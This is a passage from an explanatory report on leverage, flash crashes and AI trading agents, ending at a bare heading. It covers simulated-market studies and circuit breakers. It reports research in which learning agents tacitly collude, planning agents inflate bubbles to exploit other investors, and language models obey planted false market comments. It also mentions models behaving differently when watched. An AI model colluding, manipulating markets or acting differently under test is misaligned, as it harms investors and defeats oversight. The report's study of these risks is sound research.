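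In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun examined trading records that identified each account. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found that these traders behaved the same way when prices fell as they had on the previous three days, keeping their positions small. On this evidence, the high-frequency traders didn't set off the crash, but they were never going to hold the tens of thousands of contracts that the program was selling.

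CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on that program. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and that the program sold more than half of them after prices had started to recover. The second point fits the official timeline, in which the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time prices hit their low, and it weakens the idea that the sale alone caused the crash. The first point is less convincing, because the sale's share of the whole day's volume is a poor measure of its effect during the few minutes when buyers were disappearing.

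In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they can be filled. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much his sell orders affected the market on 6 May. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin concluded that his orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash, and attributed it more to the large sale and the state of the market at the time.

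The most plausible explanation is that a large, badly designed sale hit an already nervous market and other traders' reactions made the fall much worse. The selling program followed a fixed rule and worked as designed. The firms involved had quite different strategies, unlike in 2007, so a market can also fail because many firms stop buying at once.

### Leveraged funds in South Korea in 2026

Most leveraged funds keep their borrowing private, but a leveraged exchange-traded fund (ETF) has to follow the formula publicly. Investors can buy and sell it like a share, and it promises them a multiple of an asset's return each day. AMRO, which monitors Asian economies, gives the example of a fund that has $100 of investors' money and promises double the daily return, so it needs $200 of exposure. If the asset falls 1%, the fund has $98 left and needs only $196 of exposure, but it still has $198,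 so it sells $2. This is the same (k − 1)rA as before, with k = 2 and A = $200.

On 27 May 2026, South Korea's exchange began trading 14 such funds tied to two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. According to ANI's *Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026), the funds' assets peaked at 17.6 trillion won, then fell to 9.92 trillion as chip shares dropped by more than 30%. If both shares fell 10%, double-return funds with 17.6 trillion won in assets would have to sell about 3.5 trillion won of exposure, mostly near the end of the trading day. Since everyone knows the rule, faster traders can sell first and push the price down further.

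AMRO reports that the funds' assets were worth less than 1% of the two companies' market value, but on peak days trading in the funds reached about 40% of the turnover on Korea's main share market. A fund's size relative to a company is therefore a poor guide to its effect, which depends on how much the fund has to trade and how many buyers there are at that moment.

The evidence on leveraged ETFs is still mixed. Their investors often buy after a fall, which offsets some of the funds' selling. The Korean figures may reflect this buying, because a 30% fall in the shares should reduce a double-return fund's value by at least half, but the funds' assets fell by only 44%. Kim's *The Bank of Korea Says "Leverage ETFs Increased Stock Index Volatility"* reports an older analysis by the bank, which found that index volatility rises as the leveraged ETF market grows.

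Analysts can estimate how much leveraged ETFs trade from the funds' size and promised multiple, but the price impact is harder to measure because nobody can directly observe what the price would have been without those trades. According to Herald Corp, the Japanese bank Nomura estimates that these funds have to trade about $9 billion for every 1% move in the market. If each $1 billion moved the price by 0.1%, g would be 0.9 and the loop would be close to running away. At 0.01% per $1 billion, g would be only 0.09.

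Other factors also affected Korea's market. According to 홍 (2026), in *반도체주 쏠림에 주가 변동성 ↑*, the Bank of Korea's September report listed four sources of volatility: the market's concentration in chipmakers, sales by foreign investors rebalancing their portfolios, the build-up and unwinding of leveraged positions at home, and leveraged bets on Korean shares abroad. The main index had earlier fallen more than 12% in one day, and *Leveraged ETFs may have fuelled Kospi plunge* attributed much of that fall to Korea's dependence on Middle Eastern oil.

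The authorities responded mainly by making the funds harder to buy. They suspended new listings, banned marketing and raised the minimum deposit. After an emergency meeting on 29 July, they also planned to cap the funds' share of an investor's portfolio, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026). These measures reduce A. AMRO suggests also spreading the funds' trades over a longer period, which would reduce m by giving more buyers time to arrive.

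### Hedge funds in November 2026

AI companies' shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, as investors reassessed the likely cost and pace of AI investment. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) concludes that some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their leverage. It also cites the Korean funds as evidence that forced rebalancing can deepen a fall.

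Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade* gives figures from Morgan Stanley, which lends to many hedge funds. Net leverage among US funds that both buy shares and sell them short fell by five percentage points in one trading session, to 42%. Net leverage here means the value of the shares a fund owns minus the value of those it has sold short, as a percentage of its capital.

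A fixed leverage target doesn't explain this well, because at a net leverage below 100%, the formula implies that the average fund would buy after a fall, not sell. These funds were lowering their target, which looks more like the tightening limits in Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model, or a change of mind. Some funds may have been heavily indebted even though the average fund was not. By 23 November, hedge fund leverage was at a five-year low, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*.

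Regulators had seen the leverage building up. In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a significant rise in hedge funds' leverage in share markets, and its *Opening remarks* (2026) noted the rapid growth of leveraged ETFs, particularly those holding AI-related shares. In August, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, warned G20 finance ministers that leverage could amplify a market correction (FSB, 2026). Unlike any single fund, regulators could see the total, but they couldn't tell from it when the selling would start.

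Damage to other markets was limited in both the Korean and November episodes. The Bank's committee warns that in a more severe shock, investors with losses on shares might also sell government bonds. It cites a separate case in which hedge funds helped push up French government borrowing costs by reducing their leverage.

No one has shown that AI trading caused either the Korean episode or the November one. Both involved AI mainly because investors had bet heavily on companies that make or use it. The Korean funds followed a published formula. In Asia, managers who pick shares by studying companies led the November selling, while quantitative funds there were reducing their bets on falling prices.

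### Shared models, data and suppliers

AI could still strengthen these loops by making firms' decisions more alike. The formula for correlated positions in a portfolio can be adapted to the orders of N funds. If each order has a standard deviation of x and any two have a correlation of c, the typical size of the combined order is

$$x\sqrt{N + N(N-1)c}$$

For 20 funds with x of $500 million, this comes to $2.2 billion if their decisions are independent, $7.2 billion if the correlation is 0.5, and $10 billion if they all do the same thing. With a price impact of 0.1% per $1 billion, the first fall in price is about 0.2% when decisions are independent and 1% when they are identical. If the funds are also leveraged and hold the same shares, g is higher too, so similarity affects both the first fall and what happens afterwards.

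*Financial Stability in Focus* describes several ways AI could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. Firms might use the same few models, whether bought from a supplier or freely available, or train their own on the same data. They might also arrive at similar designs independently. In each case, their models could share the same error. Something similar happened without modern AI before the 2008 financial crisis, when widespread mispricing of debt helped fuel the bubble.

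Firms that share a model would be herding only in the loose sense that they trade in the same direction. They do not need to watch or copy each other, so a supervisor who looks for copying could find nothing wrong.

A pension fund investing for thirty years and a hedge fund investing for a week could ask the same model about the same share and sensibly make opposite trades. But the events of August 2007 suggest that firms can make the same trades even when they use different models. Firms that separately train systems to maximise return divided by volatility could also all sell when volatility rises.

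Shared suppliers create a further risk because one provider's failure can affect many firms. The November record cites recent Google Cloud and Microsoft outages as examples. If several market makers relied on the same AI service and it stopped working while prices were falling, their bids could disappear at the same time, much as bids did when firms paused their systems in 2010.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) argues that AI's effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how directly they are connected to trading and how much infrastructure they share. These are sensible things to monitor, but the framework is conceptual and Gong doesn't test it as a whole.

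In April 2025, the Bank of England found little sign that specialist trading firms were converging on one model. These firms and the hedge funds the Bank spoke to tended to build their own models, and no single technique did best across their tasks. Where they used neural networks (models that learn patterns through many layers of simple calculations), a person usually remained in the loop. That evidence is now more than a year and a half old, and it is less reassuring about agents built on large language models, because few firms can afford to develop such a model themselves.

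### How AI could make markets steadier

AI could also weaken the loop by helping other investors spot underpriced shares faster. The twenty leveraged funds sell $8 billion of shares for every 1% fall. If other investors respond by buying $5 billion for every 1% fall, net sales drop to $3 billion. That reduces g from 0.8 to 0.3, and the 2% fall grows to only 2.9%.

More varied strategies would help in a similar way. AI could make it cheaper to tailor portfolios to each client's needs, and the Financial Stability Board has suggested that this customisation might reduce correlations between investors. Better risk management could also lead funds to borrow less, so that a fall in prices would force fewer of them to sell.

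But buyers need money as well as good judgement. In August 2007, the funds best able to see that prices were wrong were often losing money, and their risk limits pushed them to sell. An AI system in the same position might correctly identify a bargain and still have to sell it. Buyers with spare cash and no pressing debts would be more useful in a crash, whether or not they used AI.

In 2024, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explored the possibility that a market of autonomous AI traders would absorb information better than one run by people but be less resilient to shocks. Both could be true because AI could correct small pricing errors so well that markets stay calm for years. That calm would lower measured volatility, which would allow funds to take larger positions under the same limits.

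## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

Too few autonomous AI traders work in real markets to show whether they would calm prices or make crashes worse. Researchers have therefore built small artificial markets, put AI traders in them and changed one condition at a time. Some of these traders are language models, which receive instructions in words and can trade straight away. Others are reinforcement-learning agents, which must first learn to trade from their profits and losses over many rounds.

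### Herding against private information

Traders herd, in the strict sense, when they follow others against their own information. In 2009 the economists Cipriani and Guarino tested 32 finance professionals in London for this behavior. Hansen and Lee repeated the experiment with language models as the traders in a 2025 Federal Reserve staff working paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*.

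An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act one at a time, and each can buy, sell or do nothing. Each sees what earlier traders did and gets a private signal about the asset's value. The signal is right 70% of the time. A market maker raises the price after a purchase and lowers it after a sale.

Whether it pays to follow the crowd depends on how fully the price reflects the earlier trades. Suppose the first two traders buy and the third gets a bad signal. In one version of the experiment, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price rises to

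$$100 \times \frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 84$$

The bad signal cancels out one of the two purchases, so the third trader should value the asset at 70 and sell. In this version, traders are always right to follow their own signal.

In the other version, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone has useful information, and raises the price only to 58. The third trader knows the information exists and should value the asset at about 69, so it should buy despite the bad signal.

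| Behaviour | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one | 46–51% | 61–97% |
| Ignored the signal | About 20% | 0–9% |
| Did the opposite of what the signal suggested (first version only) | 3.4% | 0% |

The ranges cover different versions of the experiment, and the model figures are averages across four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3 followed their signals in the vast majority of cases in the first version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Amazon's Nova Pro more often acted on one signal and did nothing after the other. When models traded without regard to their signal, they tended to trade against the crowd.

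The models relied too much on their own signals, and so missed some of the cases where following others would have been profitable. Hansen and Lee then added guidance to the prompt on when herding is optimal in theory, and the models herded more, though still not readily. This guidance went well beyond an instruction to maximise profit. The result therefore shows that models can follow advice to herd, but leaves open whether they would herd if a firm simply told them to make as much money as possible.

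The colours of the signals also affected the models' decisions. Green for good news and red for bad gave similar results to the white and blue of the original experiment, but when Hansen and Lee swapped green and red, the models made very few rational decisions. The swap did not change the odds, so the models were not simply calculating them.

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But in their simulated market, a computer draws each trader's signal separately, while many agents at real funds may read the same news service. Those agents could all sell the same share in the same minute, even if each followed its own information.

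### Similar models and shared misinformation

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act alike without observing one another. They showed seven language models 64 market situations, which varied in the gap between price and estimated value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They worked out how strongly each model traded on the gap, removed that part of its behaviour, and compared the models' remaining behaviour.

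As with the positions in a portfolio, leftovers largely cancel out in a big group only if they are uncorrelated. In the experiment, the variance of the average leftover was 0.021 for one model and could not fall below about 0.010 however many models were averaged, which implies a correlation of nearly a half between the models' leftovers. Ten models would bring the variance down to about 0.011, and adding another ninety would barely lower it further.

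The residuals were more alike between models that scored higher on general benchmarks. Sharing a developer made no significant difference. If this holds up, regulators can't expect much extra variety just because firms buy models from different companies.

The link with capability is less certain than the statistics make it look. Seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Weaker models may also look less alike only because their answers are more random. A leftover is not always a mistake, since it includes any sensible reaction the models share to a price trend.

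Ross and colleagues then simulated markets in one share, each lasting 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after about a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Each market mixed copies of a single language model with traders who bought and sold at random. The language models received recent prices, their cash and holdings, and a rough estimate of the true value.

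As language models replaced random traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. With all the random traders replaced, the average gap was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet has the best benchmark scores of the three, but it traded least aggressively on the gap and so corrected it least. The agents' agreement helped here because they had good information. Their task was also easier than real trading, since few real traders receive an estimate of the true value every round.

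In the last experiment, every agent also read the same eight market comments each round. The comments were either mixed and harmless, or they all claimed that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. If the true value has just jumped to 120 and the price is still 100, an agent that believes the estimate is 25% too high will value the share at 96 and sell when it should buy.

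| Trader | Orders in the right direction, harmless comments | Orders in the right direction, false comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 42% |

In markets made up entirely of language models, the false comments widened the average gap between price and value to between five and seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. Adding more agents increased the error because they all read the same comments.

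Two choices in the design probably exaggerate this result. The false comments included an instruction, so the test measures obedience as well as judgement. The random traders used for comparison can't read, so the comments couldn't affect them. A market of human traders would have been a fairer comparison, because people who heard the same story from eight sources might do badly too. Each condition also ran only three times.

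With accurate information, the agents clearly reduced mispricing, but they did not reduce every kind of market risk. Volatility rose with the share of language models even when the comments were harmless. Some of that increase is desirable, because a price that follows the true value has to jump when the value does.

### How learning traders come to collude

Traders can also do harm as a group when they all hold back from competing. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which a few speculators, all reinforcement-learning agents, repeatedly trade on private information about an asset. The agents learned to earn more than competition should allow, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

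The agents use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each agent keeps a table with a score for every action in every situation, and adjusts the score after each trade:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, R is the profit from that action and s′ is the situation that follows. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future profits get, and the learning rate η sets how far one result moves the score. The formula has no term for cooperation. The agent usually picks the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another at random.

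Suppose two funds both know that the supermarket's shares are worth more than their price. Buying heavily pushes the price up and gives the secret away, so each fund's average daily profit depends on what both do. The figures are invented:

| | Rival buys lightly | Rival buys heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Fund buys lightly | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| Fund buys heavily | £15,000 | £6,000 |

On any single day, a fund makes more by buying heavily, whatever its rival does. If both funds buy heavily, each makes £6,000, although each could have made £10,000.

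Over many days, a fund can do better with a price-trigger strategy. It buys lightly as long as the price behaves as expected. If the price jumps for no other reason, the rival has probably bought heavily, and the fund responds by buying heavily itself. If that response lasts for good, sticking to light buying pays when

$$\frac{10{,}000}{1-\gamma} \ge 15{,}000 + \frac{6{,}000\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

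which holds for any γ above about 0.56. An agent that values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's is well above that. No fund has to send a message, because the price carries all the information they need.

Collusion through price triggers works only if a fund can tell a rival's purchases from everyone else's. When other traders move the price a lot, a fund can infer little about its rival from a jump. Goldstein (2026), in work for the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, explains that the agents then collude through a flaw in how they learn, which he calls over-pruning. He labels price triggers "artificial intelligence" and over-pruning "artificial stupidity".

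To see how the flaw works, suppose the rival buys heavily and results are noisy. Buying heavily still earns £6,000 on average, but a single day brings either a gain of £26,000 or a loss of £14,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving out future profits for simplicity, one bad day lowers the score for heavy buying from £6,000 to

$$0.9 \times 6{,}000 + 0.1 \times (-14{,}000) = 4{,}000$$

Light buying has a score of £5,000, so the agent switches to it. It now rarely buys heavily, so it gets few new results to correct heavy buying's unluckily low score. A lucky day would have made that score too high, but the agent would have kept buying heavily until later results corrected it. Underestimates of heavy buying therefore last longer than overestimates. If bad luck leads both agents to stop buying heavily, each earns £10,000 a day, even though neither has learned anything about the other.

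This collusion hurts other investors. Goldstein reports that it makes the market less liquid and prices less informative, since the speculators hold back what they know.

Rules against cartels may not cover either mechanism. The main US law bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies between competitors, and the EU's bans agreements and concerted practices. Investigators normally look for signs of contact, such as messages or meetings, and would find none here. Rules against market manipulation don't fit well either, because a fund that buys lightly places honest orders and has no duty to trade on everything it knows.

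A regulator could look at results instead. It could run firms' algorithms together in a test market and measure how far profits rise from the competitive level towards that of a full cartel. In the example, average profits of £9,000 would be three-quarters of the way:

$$\frac{9{,}000 - 6{,}000}{10{,}000 - 6{,}000} = 75\%$$

In a real market, nobody knows the competitive level of profit so exactly, and high profits may just reflect good research.

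### Agents that plan ahead

The agents in that work react to the current situation. In a follow-up, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave them the ability to plan by considering how a trade now will change the market they face later. These agents learned to create bubbles together and then sell, which is more harmful than holding back.

Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a market with a few informed speculators, along with positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. Arbitrageurs would normally trade against a wrong price, but they have limited capacity to do so.

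Suppose the supermarket's shares are worth £5.00. Two speculators buy at an average of £5.10 and push the price to £5.20. Positive-feedback investors notice the rise and buy, pushing the price to £5.60. The speculators then sell at an average of £5.50, making 40p a share, and the price falls back towards £5.00. One speculator might not have moved the price enough to attract anyone. Arbitrageurs with plenty of money would have stopped the bubble by selling at £5.20.

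According to Goldstein, this behaviour makes prices more volatile and markets more fragile. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) summarises the finding as AI speculators manipulating positive-feedback investors. Real markets have many such investors. South Korea's leveraged funds, for example, had to buy after every rise and sell after every fall under a public formula.

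Buying to inflate a price and then selling is much closer than quietly trading less to what manipulation rules already forbid. But where a rule requires intent, the case would be hard to prove, because a prosecutor would have to prove that people intended the manipulation when they asked an algorithm only for profit and may not have known how it was making the money.

### Runs on a fund

The learning flaw that makes traders too cautious can also start a run. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues placed AI investors in a mutual fund and let each decide whether to redeem (take its money out) early or stay until the fund's investment matured. Early redemptions force the fund to sell assets that are hard to sell, and the investors who stay bear the cost, so leaving becomes more attractive as more investors leave.

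In theory, all investors should redeem if the investment is very weak and stay if it is very strong. In between, there are two stable outcomes, everyone staying or everyone redeeming, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

| Condition | Q-learning agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Investment clearly weak or strong | As theory predicts | As theory predicts |
| Investment in between | All switch at the same sharp threshold | Some redeem and some stay |
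| Added risk of default, with the expected return unchanged | Redeem too often, even when staying is better | Little change |
| Each investor gets a slightly different private signal | Persistent partial redemptions, with a bias towards leaving | Switch near the threshold that theory predicts |

Anand and colleagues attribute the excess redemptions to the "hot stove effect", named for the way someone burned once avoids the stove even when it is cold. Suppose staying pays £150 nine times out of ten and nothing if there is a default, which averages £135, while redeeming pays a certain £100. With a learning rate of 0.3, a single default lowers the agent's score for staying from £135 to £94.50. This is below £100, so the agent then redeems and learns little more about what staying would have earned.

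The language models avoided this mistake because they reasoned about the average return instead of learning from losses. But they had trouble guessing what the others would do. Models with identical instructions formed different but sensible beliefs about this, so nobody could predict how many would redeem. Private signals helped by giving each model a reason to expect that the others had received a similar signal.

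A supervisor would need to prepare differently for each of these failures. If a fund's investors used Q-learning, defaults elsewhere could leave them ready to withdraw from the fund even if it was sound. If they used language models, they might withdraw a tenth of the fund's money in one bad week and half in another that looked no worse.

### Why the results differ

The seemingly contradictory results of these studies come mostly from differences in what the traders knew and what the researchers asked them to do. Language models did not follow other traders in one market but traded alike in another, and identical models failed to agree about the mutual fund.

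| Finding | What it seems to depend on most |
|---|---|
| Language models herded less than professionals | Information and prompt: signals were separate, and guidance on herding changed the result |
| False comments turned models against the true value | Information: the same models traded correctly after harmless comments |
| More capable models acted more alike | Model, though seven models are few |
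| Learning agents colluded | Objective and learning method: they maximised their own profit over many rounds |
| Q-learning agents redeemed too often | Learning method: language models in the same game did not |
| Language models disagreed about redeeming | Information: private signals brought them closer together |

The mutual fund and the share market also required different judgments. In the share market, the models had to judge what a company was worth. The right answer was roughly known, and they tended to read the evidence the same way. In the middle range of the fund game, the right answer depended on a guess about whether other investors would panic, and models can disagree about that even when they agree closely about a company's value.

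Prompts alone can make AI traders' strategies more or less varied. In 2025, the economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built an open-source simulated stock market in which language models trade as value investors, momentum traders or market makers. The models largely kept to the strategies in their instructions. This makes the simulator useful for testing what would happen under different conditions, but the experimenter chooses the mix of strategies. If thousands of retail customers gave their agents the same popular prompt, the strategies would be much less varied than in the simulation.

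The mechanisms should carry over to real markets better than the numbers do. A false story will push agents the same way wherever they all trust it, but the five-to-sevenfold error depends on how forceful the comments were and on a comparison with random traders. Ross and colleagues point out that their market has one asset, a true value that trading can't affect and a simple form of liquidity. Neither their market nor Hansen and Lee's includes lenders who demand their money back, so both leave out the loop in which falling prices force more selling. With that loop, a small shared error could do more damage than in either experiment.

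Real markets also have defences that the simulations lack. Firms change their models, rivals enter, and people with cash may buy when a price looks too low. Most of the language models tested were small or outdated by late 2026. Newer models may be harder to fool, but if greater capability does make models more alike, more of them could share any mistakes that remain.

### Jonathan Hall's warnings and a sceptical reply

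Jonathan Hall, the Bank of England committee member who had considered a market that is efficient but fragile, gave a speech in May 2024 on how these risks could develop. In the speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagines two trading agents built on neural networks.

"Val", an AI trader, looks for shares whose prices differ from their fair value. It does this better than people, so investors move their money to Val and its imitators, and prices become more accurate. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, and funds borrow more to keep up their returns. Then something happens that the models didn't learn about in training, and it hits all of them. Hall, who became a trader in the 1990s, compares this with the near-collapse in 1998 of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included Nobel prize winners.

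"Flo" analyzes other traders instead of fair value. If it predicts that a fund will be forced to sell, it sells first. Hall worries that Flo could learn that unstable markets are the most profitable and start making shocks worse on purpose. This behavior might not be visible on ordinary days. He also notes that in work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the agents' profits were almost as high as a full cartel's in some conditions.

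His remedies include stop-loss limits, a kill switch and tests in which many agents trade together. He suggests training agents on the regulators' rule book and then checking that they have learned to comply, not just to avoid detection. Stress tests should measure losses and also search for hidden tendencies to amplify a shock. Managers would remain responsible for whatever their algorithms did.

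Hall called the speech a thought experiment about future systems and described his expectation of greater correlation as an intuition. He said AI might make markets more diverse at first and then less diverse. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point.

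By November 2026 Hall was warning specifically that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). All three concerns appear in some form in the 2024 speech. Since then, firms have begun to use agents widely, though mostly for other work, and the planning experiments have produced a rough counterpart to his invented Flo in a simulated market.

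A sceptic could argue that the worst results come from the least realistic traders. Q-learning agents usually need very many rounds against the same few rivals, in a market with fixed rules, to settle on a strategy. In a real market, a new fund could enter and take the profits that colluding funds leave behind. Hall himself noted that the Dutch markets regulator had found trading firms mostly using simple statistical models, not neural networks. The language models that firms are now more likely to adopt herded less than professionals when Hansen and Lee tested them. According to an earlier Knowledge at Wharton article, Wall Street had so far seen no scandal over AI-powered abuses.

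The lack of a scandal is the weakest part of this reply, because collusion without messages leaves little for a whistleblower to hand over, and slightly worse prices would be hard to notice. An official's remark also hints at such collusion, though it is not data. An earlier version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* cites Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, as saying there was evidence of high-frequency trading machines starting to cooperate by themselves.

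The point about new rivals is much stronger. It suggests that collusion is most likely in small markets where few firms have good information, and less likely in trading the shares of a large supermarket chain. New rivals offer less protection against a shared error, because a new fund that uses a similar model and reads the same news will probably make the same mistake. Val therefore looks like the more pressing problem of Hall's two characters.

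### Project Logos

Central banks have started running their own experiments. In Project Logos, the Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that serves central banks. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Chinese-language news report from June 2026, the joint research aims to find out whether AI agents herd, and whether circuit breakers or emergency stops could limit the damage if faulty models caused a crash.

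The work is partly a response to criticism. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor, rejected this in a letter published in April and pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations. Breeden's *Modernising money and markets*, from May, describes the joint work as developing simulation methods for studying how trading agents interact. At the end of June the work was still under way, and the central banks had announced their questions and partners but no findings.

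Judging by the earlier experiments, the project would probably find little herding if each agent got separate information and a lot if they all read the same false report. To be useful to regulators, it would have to test both conditions, along with borrowed money and several different models. Having people trade in the same market would also help the central banks see whether AI agents are worse than the investors they replace.

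Even a good simulation may miss how agents behave when real money is at stake. At Sintra, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they did and behave differently when someone is watching. An agent that recognises a test market might trade more carefully there than in a real one. The central banks could make the test harder to recognise by using realistic prices and news, and could later compare the agents' simulated trades with those of similar agents already in use at firms.

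## Trading halts and market-wide emergency stops

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move beyond a set limit. It applies to every trader in a market, so it can interrupt a loop of forced selling that no single fund can see. The evidence on circuit breakers is mixed despite their popularity, and it comes from markets of people and ordinary trading algorithms.

### How a US market-wide halt works

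US exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, the year after a severe crash. The breakers now depend on how far the S&P 500 index falls from its previous close. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) halts trading for at least 15 minutes, unless it comes at 3:25 p.m. or later. A fall of 20% (Level 3) ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, today's levels are 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600.

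NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describe the steps:

1. When a halt looks likely, exchange staff open a conference call and alert other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses.
2. When the index crosses the level, computers send out halt messages. Trading stops in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and in the options on them.
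3. During the halt, traders can cancel old orders and enter new ones for the reopening. The exchanges reject orders that demand immediate execution.
4. After at least 15 minutes, each share's main exchange holds an auction that matches the waiting orders at one price. Other exchanges then resume trading.

Trading halts automatically, but people have some control over the restart. At the New York Stock Exchange, firms called designated market makers can run the reopening auction by hand if conditions require it, so some shares resume trading late. On a sister exchange, the auctions are fully electronic. If the auction price would fall outside a set range, the system widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

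A pause helps mainly by giving buyers time to arrive. Suppose an exchange pauses the hypothetical supermarket's shares after the forty-one funds have used up every bid down to £4.60, with 13.4 million shares still to sell. During the pause, other investors hear about the fall and bid for 5 million shares at £4.85, 5 million at £4.80 and 5 million at £4.75. Together these bids cover all 13.4 million shares, so the auction sells them all at £4.75. If no new buyers come, the shares will reopen below £4.60, and the pause will only have delayed the fall.

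Fifteen minutes is also long enough for staff to check a data feed, switch off a faulty algorithm or find cash for a lender.

Regulators have had to change the trigger levels several times. The SEC recounts that the first ones were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an older share index. These equalled 12% and 19% in 1988, but rising share prices had reduced them to 4.5% and 7% by July 1996. Even after an increase to 350 and 550 points, a fall of just 4.5% halted the market on 27 October 1997. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes prices hit the second limit, which closed the market early. The exchanges then switched to percentages, starting at 10%. That threshold was too high to halt trading in the flash crash of 2010, when prices fell by 9%. The current levels date from 2012.

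### Price bands on single shares

A market-wide halt does nothing about a collapse in one company's shares. For this, US exchanges use price bands, known as limit up-limit down. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{Band} = \text{reference price} \pm (\text{reference price} \times \text{percentage})$$

The reference price is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the limits are 5% above and below it, so a share with a reference price of $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers push the best offer down to $23.75, a 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take the offers at that price or the sellers cancel them in time, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

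In 2025, shares entered this countdown 97,195 times, leading to 10,763 pauses, about 43 a day. Almost nine in ten countdowns ended without a pause, probably because trading programs quickly supplied new orders. About 65% of the pauses were in smaller companies' shares priced at $3 or more.

Because the band moves with the reference price, it catches sudden price moves better than gradual ones. A share that fell steadily by 20% over half an hour might never reach the edge of its band.

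Some exchanges now plan to trade through the night, when there are fewer buyers. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price bands of 20% between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The exchanges expected to introduce these bands on 6 December 2026. Trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches a band, but staff at the share's main exchange may halt it. A halt lasts until the overnight session ends.

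### The five-second pause in 2010

The pause in the flash crash was much shorter. CME Group's futures exchange had a function called stop logic, which guards against a cascade of stop-loss orders. These are instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level, so each sale can trigger the next. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* explains that stop logic pauses trading for five seconds so that new orders can arrive to match the waiting ones.

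Stop logic paused trading in the E-mini at 2:45:28 p.m. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, more buyers appeared and prices began to recover, even though the large selling program kept running until 2:51. CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the rally.

The timing fits that claim, but this was one event, and CME Group was judging its own safeguard. FIA adds that the gap between bids and offers soon returned to normal, while the order book stayed much thinner than before. The pause covered only the futures, and many shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes. Most people cannot do anything useful in five seconds, so the buyers who returned were presumably using programs already set up to trade.

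| Brake | What is automatic | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The halt and its minimum length | Which orders to enter or cancel, and sometimes the reopening price |
| Daytime price band | The band, the countdown and the five-minute pause | Whether to trade at the edge of the band, and what to do in the pause |
| Overnight price band | The band | Whether to halt the share |
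| Futures pause | The pause and the restart | Very little in five seconds |

### 24 August 2015

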